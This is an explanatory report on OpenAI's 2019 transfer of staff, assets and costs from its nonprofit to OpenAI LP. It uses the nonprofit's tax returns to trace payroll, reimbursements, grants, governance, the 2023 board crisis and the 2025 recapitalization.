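# OpenAI's 2019 transfer of staff and spending from its nonprofit to OpenAI LP

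## How staff, assets and costs moved to OpenAI LP in 2019

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI Inc. (the nonprofit). The nonprofit was exempt from federal tax and funded almost entirely by donations. In its California registration papers, OpenAI (2017) wrote that it hoped to build AI "as part of a larger community" and to share its plans openly. In March 2019, the nonprofit moved most of its staff and running costs into OpenAI LP (the partnership), a new company that it controlled and that could take money from investors. The nonprofit still exists and has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025.

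Much of what outsiders know about the move comes from the nonprofit's Form 990, a public form that most US organizations claiming exemption from federal tax must file every year. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page republishes figures from the nonprofit's filings for 2016 to 2024. The form reports a charity's revenue, spending, assets and debts, as well as the pay of its leading people. Pay is split into three columns: what the charity itself paid, what "related organizations" (entities tied to the charity by control) paid, and an estimate of benefits and other compensation from both. Someone who moves from the charity's payroll to that of a company it controls can therefore stay on the form, with their pay shifting from the first column to the second. However, apart from directors, officers and key employees, a charity has to name only its five best-paid current employees above $100,000, plus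 certain former ones.

### The announcement of 11 March 2019

OpenAI (2019) said it created the new company to raise money. The most striking AI systems used the most computing power, and OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than it had planned in 2015. It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, AI supercomputers, and hiring and keeping staff. A charity cannot sell shares, and OpenAI knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise capital and still put its mission first. It therefore formed a partnership that could pay investors and employees a return up to an agreed limit.

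In its announcement, OpenAI said the partnership "now employs most of our staff", around 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit governed the partnership, ran the educational Scholars and Fellows programmes, and continued to host policy initiatives. OpenAI added that day-to-day work was not changing and that the partnership would continue the nonprofit's research in reinforcement learning, robotics and language.

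One hundred people was nearly the entire staff. The nonprofit reported 113 employees for 2018, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces that year's return, and such counts normally include people who left during the year. The nonprofit reported 11 employees for 2020.

### When OpenAI formed the partnership

Sources differ by a year on when the partnership was founded. The nonprofit's return for 2019 and the *Our structure* page on OpenAI's website both give 2019. California Insider's *Closing Arguments in High-Stakes OpenAI Trial Focus on Reputation, Character*, a news report on a much later court case, dates the creation of a for-profit subsidiary to 2018.

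The 2018 return lends some support to the passing line in the trial report, which would otherwise count for little against the company's own filing. In the return's data, as printed by Siviq, the nonprofit answered yes when asked whether it wholly owned a "disregarded entity", a company that the tax authority treats as part of its owner. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists only one such entity, OpenAI GP LLC, through which the nonprofit managed the partnership. The 2018 answer doesn't name the entity, but if it was the same one, OpenAI had begun to build the structure before the end of 2018. Its legal fees are weak evidence of the same thing. They were $724,846 in 2018 and $77,913 in 2020, with no description of the work.

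The two dates are compatible if OpenAI registered one or both entities late in 2018 and began using the partnership in 2019. The partnership's Delaware registration would give the exact date. The transfer itself took place in 2019. In 2018, no related organization paid any of the people on the nonprofit's list, so any entity that already existed had not taken over their pay.

### What the nonprofit contributed

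Once the partnership existed, the nonprofit contributed tangible and intangible assets to it. OpenAI confirmed the contribution on its 2020 return but did not list the assets or give their value. It also reported making no capital contribution to a related organization during 2020, so the contribution was made in an earlier year.

The book value of the nonprofit's buildings, improvements and equipment fell from $1,597,982 at the end of 2018 to $159,048 a year later, which gives a rough idea of how much tangible property moved. Equipment fell from $1,129,038 at the end of 2018 to $2,347 at the end of 2020, while improvements to the leased offices fell much less, from $204,012 to $124,584. Judging only from these totals, the equipment seems to have gone to the partnership while the office improvements stayed with the nonprofit. In 2020 the nonprofit also sold the partnership further assets,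 rather than contributing them, for $208,690, which it reported as fair market value.

The transfer of intangible assets is harder to judge. The nonprofit carried them on its books at $31,495 at the end of 2018 and at zero a year later. These figures don't measure what the research was worth, because accounting rules generally keep internally developed work off the balance sheet. Years before the transfer, OpenAI wrote in its application for tax exemption that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops". The Associated Press quoted this statement five years after the transfer, in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, and still treated it as an open question whether the nonprofit or its for-profit subsidiary owned that property.

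ProPublica lists the nonprofit's "other revenue" for 2019 as minus $2,647,271. This may reflect a loss booked when the nonprofit contributed assets to OpenAI LP, but it could also reflect the nonprofit's share of the partnership's own losses. The summary figures do not separate the two.

### Dating the payroll switch

The pay columns date the staff's move more precisely than the announcement does. The table shows what six people earned, excluding benefits, using figures republished by ProPublica.

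| Person and role in 2019 | Nonprofit, 2018 | Nonprofit, 2019 | Partnership, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, research director | $175,000 | $29,167 | $234,274 |
| Greg Brockman, chief technology officer | $175,000 | $29,167 | $12,525 |
| David Luan, vice-president of engineering | not listed | $242,500 | $250,265 |
| John Schulman, technical staff | $541,667 | $216,667 | $250,265 |
| David Lansky, general counsel | $279,167 | $58,334 | $250,265 |
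| Christopher Olah, technical staff | not listed | $286,073 | $133,485 |

Sutskever and Brockman are the clearest cases. The nonprofit paid each of them $29,167 in 2019, which is two months' pay at $175,000 a year. If their salaries did not change in January, the nonprofit paid them for January and February and then stopped.

The partnership paid Luan, Schulman and Lansky $250,265 each in 2019, close to the $250,000 that ten months' work would pay at $300,000 a year. The returns do not state that salary, so the match is only suggestive, but the identical sums are hard to explain unless all three started on the same day at the same rate. Two months on the nonprofit's payroll followed by ten on the partnership's would put the switch around 1 March, ten days before OpenAI announced that the partnership already employed most of its staff.

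Some of the other figures fit this timing less well. Luan and Schulman received far more from the nonprofit in 2019 than the $50,000 they would have earned in two months at $300,000 a year. Bonuses paid early in the year are a likely reason. In Siviq's copy of the return, only $266,667 of Schulman's $541,667 for 2018 was base pay. Brockman's $12,525 from the partnership is too small to be ten months of his old salary, so it helps to show when the nonprofit stopped paying him but not when the partnership started.

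Olah's figures do not fit a March switch, because the nonprofit paid about 68 per cent of Olah's total for the year. If Olah earned $300,000 a year, the $133,485 from the partnership would cover a little over five months, which would put the move in late July. However, Olah's actual salary is unknown, and a bonus could distort the split here too. Most of the listed staff probably changed payroll together around the beginning of March, and at least one may have followed later.

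A few people never moved completely. For 2020, OpenAI reported that two technical staff, Jerry Tworek and Jacob Hilton, worked 20 hours a week for each entity and received nearly half their pay from each. Three others, including Amanda MacAskill of the policy staff, worked full time for the nonprofit and received no pay from the partnership. Sutskever, Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, were each listed as working 10 hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for the partnership, and all their reported pay came from the partnership.

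### The collaboration agreement

The nonprofit and the partnership shared staff and a San Francisco address, so OpenAI had to divide costs between them. Under a collaboration agreement, the partnership reimbursed the nonprofit for certain costs. According to the 2020 return, any contract between the two had to be at arm's length, meaning on terms that unrelated parties would agree to, or on terms more favorable to the nonprofit.

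For 2020, OpenAI reported a reimbursement of $3,887,133, exactly the sum of the $3,195,448 it listed on the same page for shared facilities and other assets and the $691,685 it listed for shared employees. The partnership therefore seems to have paid back the full value of what the two shared that year. For 2021, the return as ProPublica displays it lists $3,593,788 for facilities and $211,009 for employees, but only $228,827 reimbursed. Either the arrangement changed or the nonprofit began to fill in the form differently.

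The nonprofit appears to have subtracted these payments from its costs instead of counting them as income. Its 2020 revenue was $3.5 million, all from gifts, rent, investments and the sale of assets, so it could not have included a receipt of $3.9 million. The costs that the payments covered are also missing from its accounts. Apart from grants and pay, the nonprofit reported spending only $1.9 million that year, less than the partnership's bill for shared facilities alone.

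The same thing seems to have happened in 2019, more visibly. ProPublica lists the nonprofit's "other salaries and wages" for that year as minus $1,264,221. The nonprofit paid $1,152,325 to the nine people on its list who received anything from it, yet it reported only $615,645 in total pay and benefits for its entire staff. Two months of wages at the 2018 rate would have come to about $2.0 million, so roughly $3.3 million must have been deducted from the "other salaries and wages" line. The most natural explanation is that the partnership reimbursed the nonprofit for people the nonprofit was still paying. If so, the nonprofit's reported spending of $3.3 million for 2019, down from $51.5 million, is a net figure, and the nonprofit paid out more than that.

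### The debts of 2018

At the end of 2018, before the transfer, the nonprofit had assets of $25.9 million and liabilities of $23.8 million, leaving net assets of $2.2 million. Its liabilities had risen from $3.4 million a year earlier, and by the end of 2019 they had fallen to $267,941.

Siviq's copy of the 2018 return breaks the total down:

- deferred revenue, $15,339,251
- accounts payable and accrued expenses, $5,650,918
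- a payroll liability, $1,419,648
- a lease liability, $1,344,079

At the end of 2019, the nonprofit's only remaining liabilities were accounts payable and accrued expenses. The payroll liability of $1.4 million probably went to the partnership with the staff. If the nonprofit credited it against wages, that would explain part of the negative salary line, but not all of it. The nonprofit could have paid off the ordinary bills or transferred them to the partnership. The disappearance of the lease liability is harder to explain, because the nonprofit was still paying for premises in 2020.

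Deferred revenue of $15.3 million made up almost two-thirds of the total. This is money that an organization has received but cannot yet count as income, such as a gift with conditions still to meet. The nonprofit did not state where the money came from. It cannot be the $20 million gift that a donor pledged in 2017 and that arrived in 2018, because the nonprofit counted that gift as 2018 income on its return for that year. A note to the same return, OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, explains the gift's timing.

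The deferred revenue could plausibly have left the books in two ways. The nonprofit may have met the conditions during 2019 and counted the money as income, in which case it already held $15.3 million of that year's $33.6 million in reported gifts at the start of the year. Or it may have transferred both the money and the obligation to the partnership. The balance sheets for the two years are consistent with either explanation.

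## What the nonprofit's tax returns show from 2016 to 2024

OpenAI moved most of its staff and costs to the partnership in 2019. From 2019 to 2024, the nonprofit reported spending $29.6 million in total, less than 60 per cent of what it had spent in 2018 alone.

The yearly totals in the table come from ProPublica, and most of the grants and employee counts come from the returns themselves. Staff pay is the sum of the form's two salary lines, one for directors, officers and key employees and one for everyone else. It excludes benefits and payroll taxes. A dash marks a figure missing from ProPublica's summaries.

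| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Grants | Staff pay | Employees | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,807,074 | $11,237,676 | – | $6,653,149 | – | $2,569,398 |
| 2017 | $33,228,665 | $28,668,228 | – | $14,640,140 | – | $7,129,835 |
| 2018 | $49,968,631 | $51,549,009 | – | $13,190,441 | 113 | $2,172,385 |
| 2019 | $31,932,729 | $3,332,917 | $150,000 | −$994,706 | – | $30,772,197 |
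| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $12,990,543 | $10,250,005 | $613,861 | 11 | $21,263,438 |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $1,389,564 | $75,000 | $270,448 | – | $19,885,602 |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $1,294,149 | $363,333 | $98,600 | 2 | $18,635,938 |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $2,866,846 | $2,641,712 | $0 | 2 | $21,132,340 |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $7,775,308 | $7,610,333 | $12,933 | 1 | $14,048,303 |

Before the 2019 transfer, the nonprofit relied on donations and spent nearly all of them. Its spending rose by $22.9 million between 2017 and 2018 while staff pay fell slightly, so the growth came entirely from other costs. That fits OpenAI's explanation that it needed the partnership to pay for computing, although ProPublica's summary does not break down the other costs.

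The nonprofit still had ample money after the transfer. It received $33.6 million in gifts in 2019 and spent little of it. It ended the year with $30.8 million in net assets, nearly all of it cash, which was 14 times as much as a year earlier. Gifts then fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. Apart from $5.0 million in gifts in 2023, the nonprofit has since relied on its savings, and investment income made up 99 per cent of its revenue in 2024.

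OpenAI has usually completed its returns in the middle of the following November, so it may have filed the 2025 return in November 2026, but it is unclear whether that return is public yet. It should show much larger grants than in earlier years. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported awards to 208 organizations that year, worth nearly twice as much as all the nonprofit's grants from 2019 to 2024. The nonprofit planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026).

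### Where the remaining money went

Grants made up $21.1 million of the $29.6 million that the nonprofit reported spending from 2019 to 2024. In 2020, OpenAI reported giving $10 million, almost half of the grant total, to UBI Charitable, a charity in Oakland, California. UBI stands for universal basic income, the idea of paying everyone a regular sum without conditions. OpenAI described the purpose of the grant only as "Support", but in later returns it mentioned sponsoring a study of basic income. Without this grant, the nonprofit's spending in 2020 would have been $3.0 million, slightly less than in 2019.

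The other grants OpenAI listed for 2020 ranged from $7,657 to $49,766. Most went to civil rights and racial justice groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the Equal Justice Initiative and Campaign Zero. In the next two years combined, the nonprofit gave away less than $450,000.

Grants for AI research became the main expense in 2023. OpenAI gave several awards of about $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide the rules AI systems should follow. The largest grants that year were $395,000 to New York University for work on ethics and journalism, $333,333 to Duke University for research on AI and morality, and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco.

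In 2024, nearly two-thirds of the grant money went to "superalignment", OpenAI's term for research on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI listed 14 such grants totaling $4,927,000. The two largest, $950,000 each, went to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Another $1 million went to an AI safety fund. The remaining grants included $500,000 to Operation Hope for research on AI and economic opportunity, and $500,000 to the company Turnio for work on language models in education, health and economics.

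By 2023 the nonprofit had almost no staff of its own. It reported two employees that year, and of the people it listed, it paid only Chris Clark, its secretary and treasurer, who received $50,000, and Emmett Shear, who received $3,720. Shear was chief executive for ten days in November 2023, between Altman's removal and return. For 2024 the nonprofit reported one employee, presumably Clark, whose pay from it had fallen to $12,933.

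### Why the expense lines understate the activity

In every year from 2019 through 2023, the nonprofit reported less pay for its whole staff than it paid the people on its list. The comparison below uses ProPublica's figures.

| Year | Nonprofit's pay to listed people | Its two salary lines | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1,152,325 | −$994,706 | $2,147,031 |
| 2020 | $1,040,603 | $613,861 | $426,742 |
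| 2021 | $293,564 | $270,448 | $23,116 |
| 2022 | $170,000 | $98,600 | $71,400 |
| 2023 | $53,720 | $0 | $53,720 |
| 2024 | $12,933 | $12,933 | $0 |

The form reports individual pay by calendar year and expenses by the charity's own accounting method, so timing differences could explain a small gap like the one in 2021. They could not explain negative wages for a year, which could result from subtracting the partnership's reimbursements.

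On its 2020 return, the nonprofit reported $250,000 in pay for directors, officers and key employees. That equals the $50,000 it paid Clark plus the $200,000 it paid Shivon Zilis, a director. The shortfall is therefore entirely in the line for other staff, where the nonprofit reported only $363,861 in wages even though it paid five listed technical and policy staff a total of $790,603.

Payroll taxes also suggest that the salary lines understate wages. The nonprofit reported $98,526 in payroll taxes for 2020. Employers generally pay 7.65 per cent of wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, so this sum implies wages of about $1.3 million, roughly twice the total of the two salary lines. The mismatch was larger in 2019, when benefits, payroll taxes and similar costs came to about $1.6 million but the salary lines had a negative total.

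OpenAI nearly confirmed this explanation in its 2023 return, where it wrote that a related organization "paid or reimbursed" the compensation of Altman, Shear and the other officers. The nonprofit paid Clark and Shear $53,720 that year but reported no salary expense. For 2024, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit shared no paid employees with related organizations, the first such answer in the returns reviewed here that cover the question. The pay list and the salary lines for that year match to the dollar.

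However, reimbursement for shared employees may not explain the whole shortfall in 2020. OpenAI reported that 11 people received more than $100,000 from the nonprofit, but only six appear on the list. The other five must have earned at least $500,000 between them, which raises the shortfall to more than $900,000, well above the value OpenAI gave for shared employees. OpenAI may have recorded some wages in another expense line, or the partnership may have covered them as part of a different charge.

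### What the partnership paid back

OpenAI's figures for shared costs and reimbursements match less closely after 2020. The 2021 figures come from *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule attached to OpenAI's 2021 return. By 2023, the other party to these transactions was OpenAI Global LLC, another company the nonprofit controlled, instead of OpenAI LP.

| Year | Facilities and other assets | Shared employees | Reimbursed to the nonprofit |
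|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3,195,448 | $691,685 | $3,887,133 |
| 2021 | $3,593,788 | $211,009 | $228,827 |
| 2023 | $2,426,005 | $62,675 | $535,966 |

In 2021 the reimbursement was close to the value of the shared employees alone. If the nonprofit had paid for $3.6 million of facilities and recovered almost none of it, the cost would have appeared in its expenses, but OpenAI reported that the nonprofit's expenses for the whole year were $1.4 million. The partnership probably paid most of the facilities bills directly, and OpenAI probably reported the value of the shared space whether or not any money passed through the nonprofit.

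For 2023, OpenAI classed the $2.4 million for facilities as a lease to OpenAI Global rather than as sharing, but the nonprofit reported no rental income and no spending on premises. Either OpenAI Global paid the landlord itself, or the nonprofit subtracted the rent it owed from the rent it received. For 2024, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit still shared facilities and received reimbursements, but it gave no amounts.

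The nonprofit recorded rental income of $1,000,000 in 2019 and $515,000 in 2020. The 2020 rent seems to have come from an outside tenant, since OpenAI reported that it leased nothing to a related organization that year.

These practices make the nonprofit's expenses a poor measure of how much work its staff did or how much office space it managed, but a better measure of the costs it bore itself. The grant totals look more reliable. For 2023 and 2024, the listed grants to US organizations add up exactly to the totals OpenAI reported for such grants, and there is no sign that reimbursements reduced the figures.

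### GPT-3 and ChatGPT as the charity's accomplishments

On Form 990, a charity describes what its main programmes achieved and how much they cost. OpenAI included the work of the companies that the nonprofit controlled. In the 2020 return, it listed GPT-3, a large language model, among the nonprofit's research accomplishments "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." It also listed Jukebox, a system for generating music, and a service that let outside developers build GPT-3 into their products.

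The expenses listed beside these accomplishments do not include what the partnership spent on them. The nonprofit reported $10.9 million of programme expenses for 2020, all but $614,861 of which were grants. Its cloud computing expenses were $51,337, the same amount as a donation of computing services it received that year. The return can therefore include very little of what OpenAI spent on developing GPT-3.

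The contrast between the nonprofit's listed achievements and its spending was greater in 2023. OpenAI credited the nonprofit with releasing GPT-4 and making advanced models available free through ChatGPT, this time through its control of "the OpenAI for-profit entities". The nonprofit's programme expenses, excluding grants, were $34,225. OpenAI also claimed more than $15 million in grants and free use of its software for charities, nonprofits and research, although the nonprofit's own grants were $2.6 million. For 2024, OpenAI listed the video model Sora and the reasoning model o1-mini, and reported $61,733 in programme expenses, excluding grants.

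OpenAI appears to have reasoned that the nonprofit pursued its charitable purpose by controlling companies that did the research, so the accomplishments belonged in its return even though another entity paid for them. A reader who compares these accomplishments with the nonprofit's reported expenses will badly underestimate what they cost.

The returns contain no accounts for the partnership, so they do not show its revenue, its losses or its spending on computing and staff. In the returns for 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024, OpenAI left blank the columns for the nonprofit's share of a related partnership's income and assets and for its percentage of ownership. OpenAI did state that the nonprofit received no share of the for-profit's income or losses in 2023 or 2024, but this does not show how large they were.

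OpenAI's consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of the nonprofit and related entities, would probably show the for-profit's revenue and spending. OpenAI reported that independent auditors had examined these accounts for 2020 and 2023. In the 2020 return, it offered its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements on request. By the 2023 return, it was making no documents public "except as required by law".

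### Reported pay and the value of equity

The pay columns are just as incomplete for anyone with a stake in the for-profit. For 2024, OpenAI listed $240,176 in pay for Brockman from related organizations and $24,013 in benefits and other compensation. In 2026 he testified in court that he held a stake worth almost $30 billion.

OpenAI wrote in the 2024 return that three of the listed people took part in an arrangement to receive "profits interests", which give the holder a share of a company's future profits or growth. It valued the interests at $0 when they were granted, because a holder would have received nothing if the company had sold its assets and closed that day. A later rise in the company's value does not by itself count as reported pay, so a stake can be worth billions while the reported pay stays at a few hundred thousand dollars.

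The form required OpenAI to name the people in such an arrangement and give the amounts. For both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI gave only the number of people and a general description. For 2020, it had reported that nobody on the list took part in an equity-based arrangement. The returns therefore don't show when Brockman acquired the stake, how large it was or whether he was one of the three.

The nonprofit's balance sheet also omits its claim on the for-profit. At the end of 2024, the nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million, including $14.1 million in cash, and listed no value for investments. Yet OpenAI explained in the same return that the nonprofit held a small investment interest in the for-profit and was entitled to any profits above the caps. Ten months later, in *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI board chair Taylor (2025) valued the nonprofit's equity at about $130 billion. That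 figure can't be applied directly to the end of 2024 because OpenAI had just restructured the company and changed the terms of the nonprofit's stake.

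## What control and what share of profits the nonprofit kept

When the nonprofit contributed its assets to the new partnership, it kept the power to run the partnership and a claim on its profits. The nonprofit had that power immediately, but most of its claim would pay nothing until investors had received as much as 100 times their money.

### The chain of control

A board governed the nonprofit, which wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC. That company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, so it managed the partnership. The investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns but do not run the business.

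OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 lists one more company, OpenAI LLC, below the partnership. By 2024, the top of the chain of control was unchanged, but OpenAI GP LLC directly controlled four companies, which controlled eight others, and OpenAI LP no longer appeared under that name.

No outsider could elect or remove the nonprofit's directors. For 2020, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no members and that nobody else could appoint its board. For 2024, it reported that the directors were the only members and elected the board, which has much the same effect.

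When it announced the partnership, OpenAI described several rules meant to protect the mission from investors. The partnership's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and investors and employees signed agreements accepting this even if it cost them their whole stake. No more than a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout to investors and employees.

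The board had eight members in March 2019, so no more than three could hold stakes. Three members, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, worked for the partnership. The charitable foundation of a fourth, Reid Hoffman, was one of the first investors. OpenAI did not explain whether a foundation's investment counted as the director's own. If it did, Hoffman and the three employees could not all have held stakes at once.

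OpenAI classed four of its eight directors as independent for 2020, and eight of nine for 2024. The form's test of independence concerns pay and business dealings, so a director could hold a stake and still count as independent. Receiving directors' fees does not disqualify a director either. In 2024, related companies that the board supervised paid the eight outside directors between $53,494 and $143,702 each, and the nonprofit paid them nothing.

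### When the nonprofit would be paid

OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024 describes two financial claims that the nonprofit held. The first was a "small investment interest" it received for its initial contribution of assets. The second was the residual interest, a right to all profits distributed above the caps on investors and employees. OpenAI did not state the size of the investment interest or whether it was capped.

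As a simplified example of how the residual interest worked, suppose the partnership had only one investor, who put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times that amount, and the nonprofit had no other claim. The investor could receive up to $1 billion.

| Total profits paid out | To the investor | To the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
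| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The real partnership had many investors, each with a separately negotiated cap, and it also limited employees' returns. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, which would have left more of any large profits for the nonprofit. With a cap of 20 times, the investor in the example would receive at most $200 million.

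To receive any of the profits, the nonprofit also needed the partnership to distribute them. A higher valuation alone would bring it no income, and OpenAI had good reason to keep its earnings because it needed billions of dollars for computing. The nonprofit was allocated no income for 2024, as one would expect from its residual interest while investors were still below their caps. Its small investment interest might have brought it a share of the losses, but it was allocated none, and OpenAI did not explain why.

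### What the returns say about safeguards

A charity that puts assets into a profit-making venture can endanger its tax exemption if the venture mainly serves private investors. Form 990 therefore asks whether the charity follows a written policy for judging such ventures, although the tax code does not require one. For 2020, OpenAI answered no. It wrote that the nonprofit had nevertheless taken "extensive steps" to protect its exempt status:

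- keeping control of the partnership through its general partner
- requiring the partnership agreement to put the exempt purposes ahead of maximizing other participants' profits
- preventing the partnership from doing anything that would jeopardize the exemption
- requiring contracts with the nonprofit to be at arm's length or more favorable to it

OpenAI gave the same list for 2021. In its *Form 990* for 2022, it widened the third item to cover activities contrary to the nonprofit's exempt purpose. In the 2024 list, OpenAI replaced that item with a description of a structure in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through" to the nonprofit. The earlier item limited what the company could do, but its replacement seems to be about keeping the company's activities separate from the charity's for tax purposes. The change doesn't prove that oversight weakened, since OpenAI still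 listed control of the subsidiaries and the priority of the exempt purposes.

OpenAI also contradicted itself in the 2024 return. It answered yes to the question about following a written policy, then explained that the nonprofit had no written joint venture policy.

OpenAI reported having no whistleblower policy for 2020. In the 2022 return, it promised to adopt one "as part of an overall governance update". The extended deadline for that return was 15 November 2023, two days before the board dismissed Altman. By the 2024 return, the nonprofit had a policy. The form covers only the charity, so the earlier answers do not show whether the partnership, where nearly all the staff worked, had its own policy.

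### Control without a "controlled entity"

For both 2020 and 2024, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit controlled the for-profit, but answered no when asked whether it had a "controlled entity" under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code. Both statements can be correct because the section defines control narrowly, based on ownership.

The section exists to stop a subsidiary from turning taxable profit into tax-free income for its parent charity. For example, a company might pay rent to its parent and deduct that rent from its taxable income. If the charity controls the company, the section can make the charity pay tax on the rent, as well as on interest, royalties and annuities.

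According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Publication 598*, a charity controls a partnership for this purpose if it owns more than 50 per cent of the profits or capital interests. *The Tax Adviser*, an accounting magazine, gives the same threshold and cites subsection 512(b)(13)(D). Managing the partnership does not count towards the test, so a general partner could make every decision and still fail it if it owned only 1 per cent.

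OpenAI's answer therefore implies that it counted the nonprofit's share as half or less of both profits and capital, which fits a "small investment interest". The residual interest is harder to classify because it could have brought the nonprofit most of the profits if the partnership had become successful enough. OpenAI did not explain how it measured the interest.

The nonprofit's taxes could have depended on whether it controlled the partnership, because rent from a controlled entity may be taxable. For 2022, the nonprofit reported leasing facilities worth $3,752,097 to the partnership. However, its entire reported revenue that year was $44,485, so it did not record the lease as income, and the effect on its taxes may have been small.

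### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It reversed the decision within four days. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, described the pressure on the board in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Investors pushed for Altman's return. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and all of OpenAI's employees. Large numbers of employees, who were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, threatened to resign.

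The board's legal power worked as designed. The board removed the chief executive, and neither investors nor employees had the authority to overrule it. But it could not make the staff stay. If nearly all of them had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with valuable technology and almost nobody to develop it. The nonprofit had reported only two employees for 2022, so it could hardly have carried on the work itself.

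The 2019 transfer contributed to this weakness, though probably more by letting employees hold equity than by moving them to a new payroll. A charity's employees can also resign, but a charity has no shares to give them. Once employees held stakes in the partnership, a board decision made for the sake of the mission could cost them a great deal of money. Microsoft's offer to match their pay also made their threat to leave more credible.

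*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the charity law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), argued that the employees' protest would have meant more if they had not stood to profit from the company's valuation. Money may not have been their only motive, and Public Citizen accepted that they valued Altman's leadership. The available evidence does not show how much each motive mattered.

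Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz defended the directors who dismissed Altman, most of whom were independent and had no interest in the for-profit entities. They argued that if those directors acted because they could no longer supervise Altman, they were doing their duty to the charity. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave essentially that reason when she said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. The three scholars thought the legal structure depended on the directors' willingness to use it, but willingness was not enough in this case, because the directors did use it and still had to back down.

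### Public Citizen's argument and OpenAI's reply

In the letter, dated 9 January 2024, Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, asked Bonta to investigate whether the for-profit now controlled the nonprofit. If it did, he argued, the nonprofit was no longer serving its charitable purpose and the state should seek to dissolve it. He cited the pressure on the board, Microsoft's new observer seat and the departure of directors who had removed Altman. To him, those directors seemed to have lost their seats for trying to supervise the company, which suggested that the nonprofit had become "the subordinate partner".

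Weissman inferred this from a single episode and acknowledged that many facts were unclear, including which board Microsoft would observe. The letter also overstated the turnover, since Adam D'Angelo, who took part in the dismissal, stayed on the board. Even so, a board that has to abandon its most important decision within days hardly seems fully in control.

Public Citizen also wanted the state to value what the nonprofit owned. The nonprofit reported assets of about $18.5 million, but the letter treated the nonprofit's control of the company and right to future profits as far more valuable. Buyers would pay extra for control because they could then drop the rule that put the mission before profit. Weissman later estimated this control premium at $30 billion or more, according to The Markup (2025).

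OpenAI says the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter to Bonta dated 15 May 2025, OpenAI defended its charitable record and accused its critics of "serious misconceptions". The letter responded to a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, not to Public Citizen's earlier letter.

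### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI had by then dropped its first restructuring proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it did so after pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. In an interview, *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Chan Loui welcomed the new promise of nonprofit control but asked what would back it up.

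The recapitalization, announced on 28 October 2025, turned the for-profit into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its residual interest for ordinary shares. OpenAI put the foundation's stake at 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion at closing, compared with roughly 27 per cent for Microsoft and 47 per cent for employees and other investors.

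The exchange gave the nonprofit more in moderately successful outcomes and less in extremely successful ones. In the example above, a 26 per cent share of a $500 million payout would give the nonprofit $130 million, while the residual interest would give it nothing. At $10 billion, it would receive $2.6 billion instead of $9 billion. The two arrangements would give it the same amount if the total payout were about $1.35 billion. The example cannot establish whether the real exchange was fair, because that depends on all the investors' caps and on how likely each outcome was.

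The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which restores some of the potential gains it had lost. The warrant pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The closing figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion, so it would have to be worth around $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out if the number of shares stayed the same.

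The Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI Group but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or create other shares that can vote for directors, apart from certain Class B shares. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, but it must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or a material reduction in the shares' rights. This gives the state time to respond, but the memorandum does not explicitly grant it a veto.

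Both states added conditions on safety. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can block a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but may observe its board meetings.

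These terms are more specific than the 2019 safeguards, and OpenAI has now promised them to state officials as well as investors. But they do little about the problem that defeated the board in 2023, because employees still own shares and can still leave together.

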